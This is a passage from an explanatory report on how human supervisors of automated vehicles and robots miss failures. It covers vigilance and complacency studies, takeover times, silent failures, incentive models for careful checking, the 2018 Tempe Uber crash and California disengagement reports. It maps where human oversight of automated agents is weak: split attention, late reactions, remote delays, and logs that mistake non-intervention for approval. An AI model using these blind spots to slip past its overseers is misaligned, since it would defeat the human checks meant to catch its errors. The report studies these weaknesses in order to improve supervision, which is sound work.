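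When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, appears in people whose only task is watching.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A supervisor who answers messages or watches four vehicles at once is therefore more likely to become complacent than one who has a single screen and no other duties, though the second may get more bored.

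### When checking less makes sense

Checking a reliable system less often is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that each look at the vehicle's screen costs the supervisor five cents in delayed messages, and that a problem nobody catches costs $20 on average. If 5% of time windows contain a problem and a look always catches it, each look saves $1 on average. If only 0.05% do, each look saves one cent, which is less than it costs, so the supervisor should answer messages instead. But if the problems include injuries to pedestrians and cost $20,000 on average, each look saves $10 even at the lower rate.

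A low detection rate doesn't prove complacency, because anyone who looks at a screen only some of the time will miss some failures. A researcher would also have to work out how much checking was warranted, which depends on how often the system fails, how serious the failures are and what else the person has to do. The people in the 1993 experiment may have divided their attention sensibly, given how the system had behaved up to then.

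For an engineer who trains on the log, however, a miss does the same damage whether or not the supervisor had a good reason not to be watching. Suppose the supervisor used to watch every window, with m at 30% and f at 2%, and now watches every other window with the same care. The miss rate m rises to 65%, and f falls to 1%. A non-intervention used to multiply the odds of acceptable behavior by 3.3 and now multiplies them by only 1.5, even if answering messages during the other windows is the best use of the supervisor's time.

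The evidence is even weaker if the supervisor chooses when to look. Someone who trusts the vehicle on straight roads and looks up only at junctions will miss nearly every problem in between. A longer record without interventions doesn't help, because the straight roads still go mostly unwatched.

### Looking without being ready to act

Some supervisors watch the agent and still fail to intervene. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automated driving. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag.

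Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and the drivers' duty to supervise it. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not realize they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

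With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from about 19% to 39%. The figure also combines results for the bag and the car, and some drivers may have been less concerned about hitting a bag. But the result shows that people can watch attentively and still leave a dangerous situation to the machine.

The delivery vehicle's supervisor could make the same mistake. If the vehicle has stopped for every child so far, the supervisor may see a child in the road, expect the vehicle to stop again and intervene too late to prevent a collision. An eye-tracking camera would not detect this mistake, because the supervisor would have been watching the road the whole time.

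*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, also found a gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. Drivers who supervised a partly automated car made their first relevant maneuver significantly later than drivers in manual control, with less time left before a collision. The study found only an isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, which the paper suggests was due to chance. The supervising drivers had their hands off the wheel, so some of their delay may have been physical.

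Researchers sometimes infer trust from the lack of intervention itself. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), an experimenter in the back seat acted as the automated driving system. After only a couple of hours with the system on public roads, most participants let the car make an evasive maneuver when a hazard suddenly appeared. The researchers concluded that these participants trusted the car. They cited earlier work that links trust to inaction, but they did not measure trust with a questionnaire. Participants who were too surprised to react would have produced the same result.

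### A robot-correction study with inconsistent figures

If trust makes people check less, they should miss a larger share of a capable robot's failures than of a clumsy one's. Wang and colleagues predicted this. They reported the opposite, but the figures in their paper are inconsistent.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a colored shape into the matching hole. They could push the arm toward a different hole whenever they wanted. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that each success would increase their pay. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the maximum payment.

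According to the paper, people missed 2.8% of the needed corrections with the capable robot and 11.3% with the less capable one. In attempts where the robot would have succeeded on its own, they made unnecessary corrections 9.8% of the time with the capable robot and 2.0% with the less capable one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard.

The paper also reports a false omission rate of 7.1% for the capable robot and 4.1% for the other, but these figures don't match what we calculate from the study's design. Thirty people supervised the capable robot, which had 480 planned failures and 1,440 planned successes. If they missed 2.8% of the failures, they left about 13 failures and 1,298 successes uncorrected, which makes a false omission rate of about 1%. For the other robot, the same calculation gives about 162 uncorrected failures and 470 uncorrected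 successes, or 26%. Averaging over participants could shift these results somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference.

One explanation is that the paper attached some of its rates to the wrong robot. The number of corrections provides another test. Wang and colleagues recorded 539 with the capable robot and 1,411 with the other. The table compares three ways of assigning the rates. Each false omission rate cell gives the paper's figure first, then the calculated one.

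| Assignment of the rates | False omission rate, capable robot | False omission rate, other robot | Calculated corrections, capable robot | Calculated corrections, other robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 7.1% / 1.0% | 4.1% / 26% | 608 | 1,287 |
| All three rates exchanged | 4.1% / 3.7% | 7.1% / 8.5% | 455 | 1,447 |
| Only missed corrections and false omissions exchanged | 4.1% / 4.0% | 7.1% / 7.9% | 567 | 1,409 |

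Swapping all three rates fits the false omission rates fairly well, but not the number of corrections. If people had made unnecessary corrections in only 2.0% of the capable robot's successful attempts, about 29 of its 539 corrections would have been unnecessary. That would leave about 510 necessary corrections for 480 failures, which is impossible.

The figures fit best if the paper swapped the two robots' labels for missed corrections and false omissions but not for unnecessary corrections. In that case, people missed 11.3% of the needed corrections with the capable robot and 2.8% with the other, as the researchers had predicted. The same swap fits the paper's rates for the second half of the session.

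This is only an inference from the arithmetic. The paper states its result the same way in the abstract, the analysis and the discussion, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain. The direction matters a good deal for anyone who learns from the uncorrected attempts. With the printed rates, the absence of a correction multiplies the odds of success by about 32 for the capable robot and 9 for the other. With the best-fitting assignment, it multiplies them by about 8 for the capable robot and 35 for the other.

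Under the best-fitting assignment, people also missed more necessary corrections and made more unnecessary ones with the capable robot. A change in how readily they intervened can't explain both increases alone, but less careful watching could. However, unnecessary corrections of the capable robot varied so much between participants that a few people may have made many of them.

Under either reading, the study is a poor test of complacency toward a reliable agent. Even the capable robot was set to fail one attempt in four, so people had good reason to keep watching it. People also missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which suggests they were still learning the task at first.

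### What careful checking costs

A supervisor may know exactly how often the agent fails and still check too little, because careful checking takes effort and rarely changes the result. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. An organization may then prefer to rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, use AI less, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

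Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a mathematical version. A worker reviews the output of an AI system that is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e, which has a personal cost c(e), and corrects an error with probability q(e). The final output is therefore correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If the employer can't observe effort and pays an amount R for each correct output, a little more effort raises the worker's expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and their cost by c′(e), where the dashes denote the rate of change. The worker stops adding effort when the two are equal, so to obtain effort e the employer has to pay

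R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

If p falls to a tenth of what it was, R has to rise tenfold.

Suppose that carefully checking one window of driving takes effort the supervisor values at 10 cents and catches 80% of problems, while not checking catches none. If the operator pays the supervisor R for each window that turns out well, and a fraction p of windows have problems, checking raises the supervisor's expected pay per window by R × p × 0.8. If 5% of windows have problems, R has to be at least $2.50 to make checking worthwhile. If 0.5% do, R has to be at least $25, and the operator pays this for nearly every window because nearly all of them turn out well.

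More complicated payment rules may cost less. Yin and colleagues also consider all rules that depend only on which outputs were correct and never pay less for a better result. They prove that, under these rules, expected pay for workers who value every dollar equally must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). When p falls from 5% to 0.05%, 1/p rises 100-fold but log(1/p) rises only about 2.5-fold. This is a lower limit, so the actual cost could be much higher, and even the limit grows without bound as p approaches zero.

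The result also depends on the model's assumption that payments can't be negative, which prevents the employer from fining a worker for missed errors. A large fine that rarely applies could encourage checking at little cost to the employer, although few workers would accept it and the law might forbid it.

The rules also depend only on whether the final output was correct, regardless of who made it correct. An operator who rechecks interventions could instead pay the delivery vehicle's supervisor for each real problem they catch. If 0.5% of windows had problems, a bonus of $25 per catch would make checking worthwhile. The supervisor would catch about four problems in 1,000 windows and earn $100, compared with nearly $25,000 if the operator paid $25 for every good window. But as the vehicle improves, the supervisor might wait weeks for a bonus, and they would earn more if the vehicle drove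 badly. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors, so that the reward for checking depends on how often the employer plants them rather than on p.

Bastani and Cachon's argument is weaker when people can tell where an agent is likely to fail. The Wharton summary therefore recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If all of the vehicle's failures happen at construction sites, and these make up 5% of its windows, an overall failure rate of 0.5% means a 10% failure rate at those sites. The operator could then pay $1.25 for each good window at a construction site and nothing for checking elsewhere.

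The model describes people who care only about money and effort. Real supervisors may also check carefully because they don't want anyone to get hurt, as the mammogram readers in England may have done. Even so, an operator can't assume that the same pay and instructions will produce the same care after the agent improves.

### Making supervisors accountable

An organization can also ask supervisors to justify what they let through. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) tested the effect of accountability in six experiments with 1,370 people. They define complacency more narrowly than most automation research does, as an employee intentionally neglecting to check AI output.

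In an experiment by Le and Kunz, participants played marketing agency employees reviewing four AI-written posts for a clothing store. Two posts contained errors: one stated that the store was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on all orders. The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

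People who felt less accountable had higher complacency scores. Each additional point raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 75% and the false shipping offer by about 60%, but did not significantly change the odds of accepting the accurate posts. A second experiment with 160 retail workers found a similar pattern, and their experience in the industry made no significant difference.

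These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. Le and Kunz found no significant direct link between feeling accountable and accepting the false posts, only an indirect one through the complacency score. Their analysis also relied on how accountable people said they felt, not just on the instructions they had received. People who feel accountable may be more careful for other reasons, so directly comparing the errors the two groups accepted would be more convincing.

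Another experiment matches the earlier finding about competing tasks. Participants had to process a refund request in which the AI had left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when participants had both a complicated procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks. In the other three combinations of procedure and workload, the link was weak and not statistically significant.

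How people are held accountable may matter too. In an experiment about a warranty claim, Le and Kunz told some participants that the company would judge them on whether they followed its review procedure, and others that it would judge them on the results of their decisions. More complacent participants were more inclined to accept wrong AI output when judged on procedure, but not significantly so when judged on results.

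All six experiments used imagined office tasks, and none followed people as they came to trust an agent over weeks of good work. The participants were more like a programmer reviewing a software agent's changes than someone watching a moving vehicle. Judging supervisors by results also works only if somebody discovers the bad results. If the delivery vehicle runs a red light and nobody is hurt, the supervisor who missed it may never have to explain why.

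## Is there enough time to intervene?

A supervisor who watches carefully and expects trouble can still intervene too late, because intervening takes time and the agent keeps moving meanwhile. In a vehicle, the supervisor has to notice a change, judge whether it is a problem, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot to the controls. The vehicle then takes time to respond.

If a supervised car is travelling at 20 meters a second (72 km/h) and these steps take 2.5 seconds altogether, the car covers 50 meters before the brakes start to slow it. The split of the 2.5 seconds between the steps is invented.

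| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.8 s | 16 m |
| Judging | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Deciding | 0.4 s | 8 m |
| Moving to the controls | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Regaining control | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Total | 2.5 s | 50 m |

Firm braking then takes about another 29 meters to stop the car. If a child steps out 60 meters ahead and the car doesn't react, the supervisor brakes with 10 meters left and the car hits the child at about 16 meters a second. If the child steps out 40 meters ahead, the car hits the child after two seconds, before the supervisor's foot reaches the pedal. By contrast, a delivery vehicle traveling at 5 meters a second covers only 12.5 meters during the same response and stops within another two.

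Even an attentive supervisor cannot prevent a failure that unfolds faster than they can respond. If a person supervising a car takes 2.5 seconds to respond, a system that logs five times a second would record 12 uncorrected steps before the intervention. If the car instead swerves into the next lane and returns within a second, the log may show no intervention because the swerve is over before the supervisor can act.

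The miss rate therefore can't be lower than the share of failures that happen too fast for anyone to stop. These failures go uncorrected however long the record is, like the flaw that the camera can't show.

### How long people take after an alert

Takeover time runs from the moment control is needed or requested until the person has it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. It measured takeover time up to the driver's first braking, steering or button press, which excludes the time the car needs to respond. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds.

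The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because people take longer when they can afford to. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In urgent situations the mean was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Comparisons within studies showed how much other conditions matter:

- Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.
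- Having closed eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this.
- Taking over for the second time in an experiment saved a full second compared with the first.

An average response time can look safe even when some people respond too slowly. If a hazard leaves three seconds to respond, a mean of 2.7 seconds gives little indication of how many people will be too late. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two of the same researchers, points out that collisions come from the slow end of the distribution, and that the analysis covered how soon people took over but not how well they then drove.

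The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment in which 97 people in driving simulators read, ate, drank, played Tetris or watched a film while the car drove itself. A beep and a visual signal then prompted them to take over. Current rules for one type of automated lane-keeping system allow 10 seconds to do so. Participants weren't told about this limit. Many still tried to take over quickly, but some needed longer than 10 seconds.

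Participants with phones often continued what they were doing as they began to drive, which shortened their takeover times but didn't make the takeover safe. People also rarely checked their mirrors. A takeover time can therefore end well before the driver understands the surrounding traffic. A literature review in *Modeling driver behavior during automated vehicle platooning failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that drivers may need up to 40 seconds to regain their normal control of the vehicle.

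All participants in the UK study received an alert, as did those in most of the earlier research. Only 34 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis came from conditions without one. With an alert, the driver doesn't have to notice the problem or decide whether action is necessary. The supervisor of a learning agent usually gets no alert, because an agent that mistakes a child for a shadow doesn't detect a problem that would trigger one.

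In studies that directly compared conditions with and without an alert, the alert saved an average of 0.58 seconds. Across all the studies, however, the mean time was slightly shorter without an alert (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because the cars without alerts were mostly partly automated ones whose drivers had to watch the road anyway, while drivers who received alerts were often free to do something else. The direct comparisons are therefore a better measure of an alert's effect.

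### When nothing warns the supervisor

Researchers call a failure without any warning a silent failure. Such failures have played a part in several fatal road crashes, but far fewer experiments have tested them than have tested failures with a warning. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, asked 20 people to supervise a simulated car as it steered around bends at 8 meters a second. In every 15-second trial, the steering developed an error. Some errors would have taken the car off the road in little more than two seconds, while others were too slight to do so before the trial ended. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

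The car left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but participants responded more slowly to gentler failures. For each extra second before the car would leave the road, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to act. On the fitted line, people with two seconds available respond after about one second, and people with six respond after about 3.5. A slow drift therefore leaves more time to recover after someone responds, but the car also drives badly for longer before anyone intervenes. Mole and colleagues suggest that people may add up the error they see over time, so a small error has to last longer before it prompts a response.

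The researchers used the spread of responses to predict how drivers outside the study would do. If a failure leaves the driver two seconds to respond, their model predicts that the car will leave the road in 1.3% of cases, or 4.4% if the driver is also listening for particular letters in a stream of speech. They regard these figures as a best case because their participants saw a failure in every trial, with no traffic and little to look at except the road.

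A driver who doesn't expect a failure would be slower to respond. According to the meta-analysis, people need an extra second for a first takeover, and Mole and colleagues added that second to their predictions for two examples. In one, a car stops turning on a rural bend at 60 mph, which leaves the driver 1.6 seconds to intervene. In the other, a car stops turning on a motorway bend at 70 mph, which leaves 2.7 seconds. With the added second, they predict that more than 75% of these failures would end with the car out of its lane.

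More realistic hazards produced more misses. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through silent failures in a simulated city, with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Every driver had practiced with one such failure beforehand. The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 reported events, or about 15%. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds, yet drivers acted an average of only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. That margin was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds shorter for hazards hidden at first than for visible ones.

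The other 85% of events don't show that drivers would have avoided a crash, because when a driver took over in time, the simulator paused and skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the hazard. With 1.1 seconds left, a car going 10 meters a second has 11 meters to stop and needs about 7. At 20 meters a second, it has 22 meters but needs about 29, so it can't stop in time.

McDonald and colleagues found a smaller difference between silent and alerted failures. Their 64 drivers sat in a simulated car that followed others closely at 65 mph until the car ahead braked, or changed lanes and revealed a stalled vehicle. Median takeover times were longer without an alert in every condition, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers call this a "best case scenario" because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused.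 They also excluded 11 of the 256 drives because they ended in crashes, which may have removed some of the slowest responses. *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, which covers the same combination of conditions, concludes that silent failures do lengthen takeover times and reduce the safety margin afterwards.

People take even longer to intervene when they are busy with another task. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues), the automation failed without alerting the drivers, some of whom were doing a visual task unrelated to driving. These drivers responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often than the others.

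### Controlling a vehicle from a distance

A remote supervisor, like the one who watches the delivery vehicle from the control room, goes through the same steps over a network connection, which adds a delay in each direction. If the camera image takes 0.2 seconds to reach the screen and the command takes 0.2 seconds to travel back, a vehicle moving at 20 meters a second covers 4 meters before the supervisor can see a new hazard, and another 4 meters while the command to brake travels back.

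Adding 0.4 seconds to a 2.5-second response matters because it reduces the small margin that remains at the end. In the simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues, people who had two seconds available took over with about one second left on average. The researchers counted a failure as unsafe if less than half a second remained. An extra 0.4 seconds of delay would cut the average margin to about 0.65 seconds and raise the share of unsafe outcomes from about 1% to more than a quarter, by a rough calculation from their figures. This assumes that remote supervisors otherwise respond as quickly as the participants did.

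Delay also makes the vehicle harder to control after the takeover. A person who turns the joystick sees no effect for 0.4 seconds, may turn it further, and then has to correct a swerve that is larger than intended.

People take longer to notice a hazard through a narrow camera view. If a camera covers 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead, a cyclist approaching along a side street may enter the picture only when the vehicle has almost reached the corner. A driver in the car could have turned to look.

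Remote supervisors also can't feel the vehicle move. Someone inside a car may feel a sudden swerve or hard braking before understanding what they see. Mole and colleagues note that their simulator lacked motion and engine and road noise, which may have slowed participants' responses because motion and noise can indicate a failure. The participants resembled remote supervisors in this respect, although they had a large projection screen and no transmission delay.

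### When people actually take over

Supervisors may wait much longer to intervene when they must decide for themselves whether anything is wrong than when the failure is clear. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded when eight people took over from a simulated robot arm as it learned three object-handling tasks. The participants all had experience with remotely controlled robots. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a special mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

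To find out what prompted the takeovers, the researchers first trained another agent to do each task well. They used its learned values to score every step in two ways:

- The action score compares the value of the robot's action with the value of the best action in the same situation.
- The progress score is V(now) − V(k steps earlier), where V estimates how close the robot is to success. A score near zero means that the robot has stalled, and a negative score means that it has lost ground.

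The action scores were nearly the same at steps with and without an intervention, but the progress scores clearly differed. People typically took over after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had started moving away from it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested how well each score predicted interventions in data they had set aside. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the factor by which one step without an intervention multiplies the odds that the robot's action was good or, in the bottom row, that the robot was making progress.

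| Steps flagged | Flagged steps with an intervention | Interventions that fell on flagged steps | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1 |
| For a poor action | 11.4% | 44.9% | 1.05 |
| For stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% | 1.16 |

The supervisor did not intervene at 88.6% of the steps flagged for a poor action. If we treat every poor action as unacceptable, that is the miss rate, and the lack of intervention at a single step provides almost no evidence about the action taken there. Even when progress stalled, the supervisor usually did not intervene at any given step, though a stall lasts many steps and gives the supervisor many chances to act.

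Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor reacts to each action separately. It is therefore a poor model of these people, who seem to have judged how the attempt was going rather than each action. A robot that reaches in slightly the wrong direction may recover on the next step, and a person who took over at every such error would hardly ever let it act.

Human reaction time probably explains part of the result. A step lasts only a fraction of a second, so by the time a person reacts to a bad action, the robot has taken several more. The action at the moment of takeover may be good. Depending on the participant and task, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. An intervention is therefore good evidence that something went wrong recently, but much weaker evidence that the action it replaced was bad.

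The study has other limits. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the instructions may have encouraged the pattern the study found. An action can also be less than ideal but still acceptable, so the 89% figure overstates how many real problems went uncorrected. Still, the pattern held for all eight participants and all three tasks.

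For the delivery vehicle, this pattern would mean that a supervisor takes over when it has blocked a junction for ten seconds, but not when it cuts in front of a cyclist. Cutting in is more dangerous, but it is over in a moment and the vehicle keeps making progress. Supervisors would probably react faster on a street than to a simulated arm that fumbles with a can, because they know that one bad move can injure someone. But they have little time to recognize a single bad move, and if the cyclist brakes and nobody is hurt, they no longer have a reason to take over. The log then contains no correction, and a learning method may treat that stretch as good driving.

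## What have safety drivers and remote operators missed in practice?

Field evidence of what safety drivers and remote operators miss comes mostly from crashes and from the interventions that companies record, so it rarely includes problems that led to no intervention and no damage. Researchers who run an experiment know which failures their participants missed because they planted those failures themselves, but nobody has a full list of the failures that occur on public roads.

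### The Tempe crash

An unusually well-documented failure to intervene happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving division, with a safety driver behind the wheel, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensor data and video of the driver.

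| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looking down |
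| 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still moving at 39 mph | Steered left |

The software never recognized the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, because a false alarm might cause a violent maneuver. The car gave no alert during that second. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which left the safety driver as the last check.

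The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes of the trip. For 34% of that time, the driver was looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

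About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because its system was disengaging, and the driver took control three seconds later. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not. Asking supervisors afterwards what they were watching is therefore not a reliable substitute for recording it.

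Uber originally put two people in each test car, a driver and a colleague who took notes on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, it made note-taking simpler with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention.

A camera already faced the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, retraining nine and dismissing the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in the Tempe crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Her managers treated the absence of complaints as a sign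 that all was well, and a learning method can build in the same mistake if it treats the absence of intervention as a sign that a car drove acceptably.

### What the log of that trip would have taught

Suppose an engineer had trained a new version of the software on this trip and counted every ten-second window without an intervention as approval. The driver gave control back to the car 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash and did not intervene again until she steered just before the impact. The engineer would have counted 114 windows in a row as acceptable before the one in which she steered.

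The car's behavior was probably acceptable most of the time, but the safety driver's lack of intervention adds little evidence of that. Suppose she would have missed 30% of brief problems while watching the road, and would have intervened in 2% of cases where the car's behavior was acceptable. Suppose also that she looked down 34% of the time, regardless of what the car was doing, and never intervened while looking down. Her overall miss rate (m) is then about 54%, and her rate of unnecessary intervention (f) is 1.3%. A non-intervention therefore multiplies the odds of acceptable behavior by 1.8, compared with 3.3 for a driver who never looks away.

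With a method that labels each step separately, the engineer would also approve part of the last window. Sirius, the system for robot arms, discards the two seconds before each takeover and keeps what came earlier. Under that rule, the engineer would keep about 3.6 seconds in which the car had already detected the woman but drove on at about 44 mph without determining what she was doing. The collision would have alerted the engineer to this error. But if the woman had walked a little faster and cleared the lane, there would have been no collision and probably no intervention, and the whole approach would have been logged as good driving.

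Something similar may have happened earlier in the trip. On the first lap of the route, the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels more than 500 meters in that time. There was no incident, so the log shows only two or three blank windows.

The wider record also looked reassuring, but it may have been weak evidence about the software's flaw. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The flaw mattered most when the software failed to settle on a classification for someone who was crossing. Judging it depends on the number of those encounters, which may have been a tiny fraction of 50,000.

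This trip shows that a driver can spend a third of a trip not watching the road without leaving a trace in the record of interventions. The NTSB investigated it because somebody died, so it can't show how often safety drivers look away or what share of problems they miss. The 18 violations don't give a rate either, since managers mostly checked drivers someone had already reported.

### California's disengagement reports

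A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control. From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies to report their test cars' disengagements every year. Journalists and investors often used the figures to rank companies. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies had to report a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

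Each company decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers left takeovers they considered unnecessary out of their reports. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* explains that Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and disregarded cases in which nothing bad would have followed. However, the *Final Statement of Reasons* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which collected the reports, states that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

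Even if every company followed the same rule, a low number of disengagements could have several explanations. The table shows four invented companies that each drive 100,000 miles and report 16 disengagements.

| | Problems | Missed by the driver | Interventions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, busy streets, alert driver | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Weak software, quiet streets, alert driver | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
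| Weak software, busy streets, passive driver | 80 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Weak software, busy streets, alert driver, selective reporting | 80 | 16 | 64 | 16 |

The company with the passive driver has 16 times as many missed problems as the one with good software, but its report would not show this. Pressure to keep the number of takeovers low can make drivers miss even more. Safety drivers should take over whenever they have doubts, but if every takeover makes their employer look bad, they may wait for clearer evidence. They then miss a larger share of problems, while the published figure improves.

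Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyzed the first set of reports, which covered about 460,000 miles from September 2014 to November 2015. Google accounted for 92% of the miles and reported about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Mercedes-Benz reported about 980, nearly 900 times as many. Tesla reported none and provided no other data. Without Tesla's mileage, readers can't use its report of zero to put an upper limit on how often problems occurred, even if its drivers were fully alert.

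Dixit and colleagues distinguished automatic disengagements, in which the car detects a fault and alerts the driver, from manual ones, in which the driver decides to take over. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both. In months with more automatic disengagements per mile, drivers also chose to take over more often (correlation 0.73). Dixit and colleagues attribute this mainly to trust, since drivers who have just seen the system fail should be more willing to step in.

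If they are right, fewer visible faults would make drivers less likely to intervene, even when the remaining faults are ones the car can't detect. But the correlation has other possible explanations. Difficult streets would raise both rates, and better software would lower both. Pooling two companies with such different rates could also produce a correlation by itself.

According to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, Boggs and colleagues studied 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California and stressed the need to separate disengagements by the car from those by people. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites research in which automatic disengagements became less common while the rate of manual ones stayed high, and interprets this as continued distrust. It is equally plausible that drivers kept catching failures that the cars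 couldn't detect. We can't tell which explanation is right from a count of takeovers, because it doesn't show how many were necessary or how many necessary ones never happened.

The reports also lack the information needed for a fair comparison. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argues that it is often impossible to quantify how safe a system is without data on where and when disengagements occurred. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue more generally that data that regulators collect for monitoring can be accurate and still not support a ranking, because companies choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies.

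Waymo changed its view of disengagement figures within a year. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved to one disengagement per 11,017 miles, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". A year later, it said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements give a meaningful signal about readiness for commercial use, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen by 134% in 2019.

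The final report covered more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. The California DMV repeated in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the figures were not designed for comparing companies. It dropped the reporting requirement in April 2026 because, it said, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

Companies now have to report other events, including hard braking by test cars on faster roads. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed and decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. This is an improvement, because sensors can record hard braking whether or not the safety driver is paying attention. But these reports miss cars that fail to brake when they should. The car in Tempe slowed by only about 2 meters per second in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Its system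 also logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. A rule about system failures therefore might not have covered its error either, and a crash report would have covered it only after the woman's death.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

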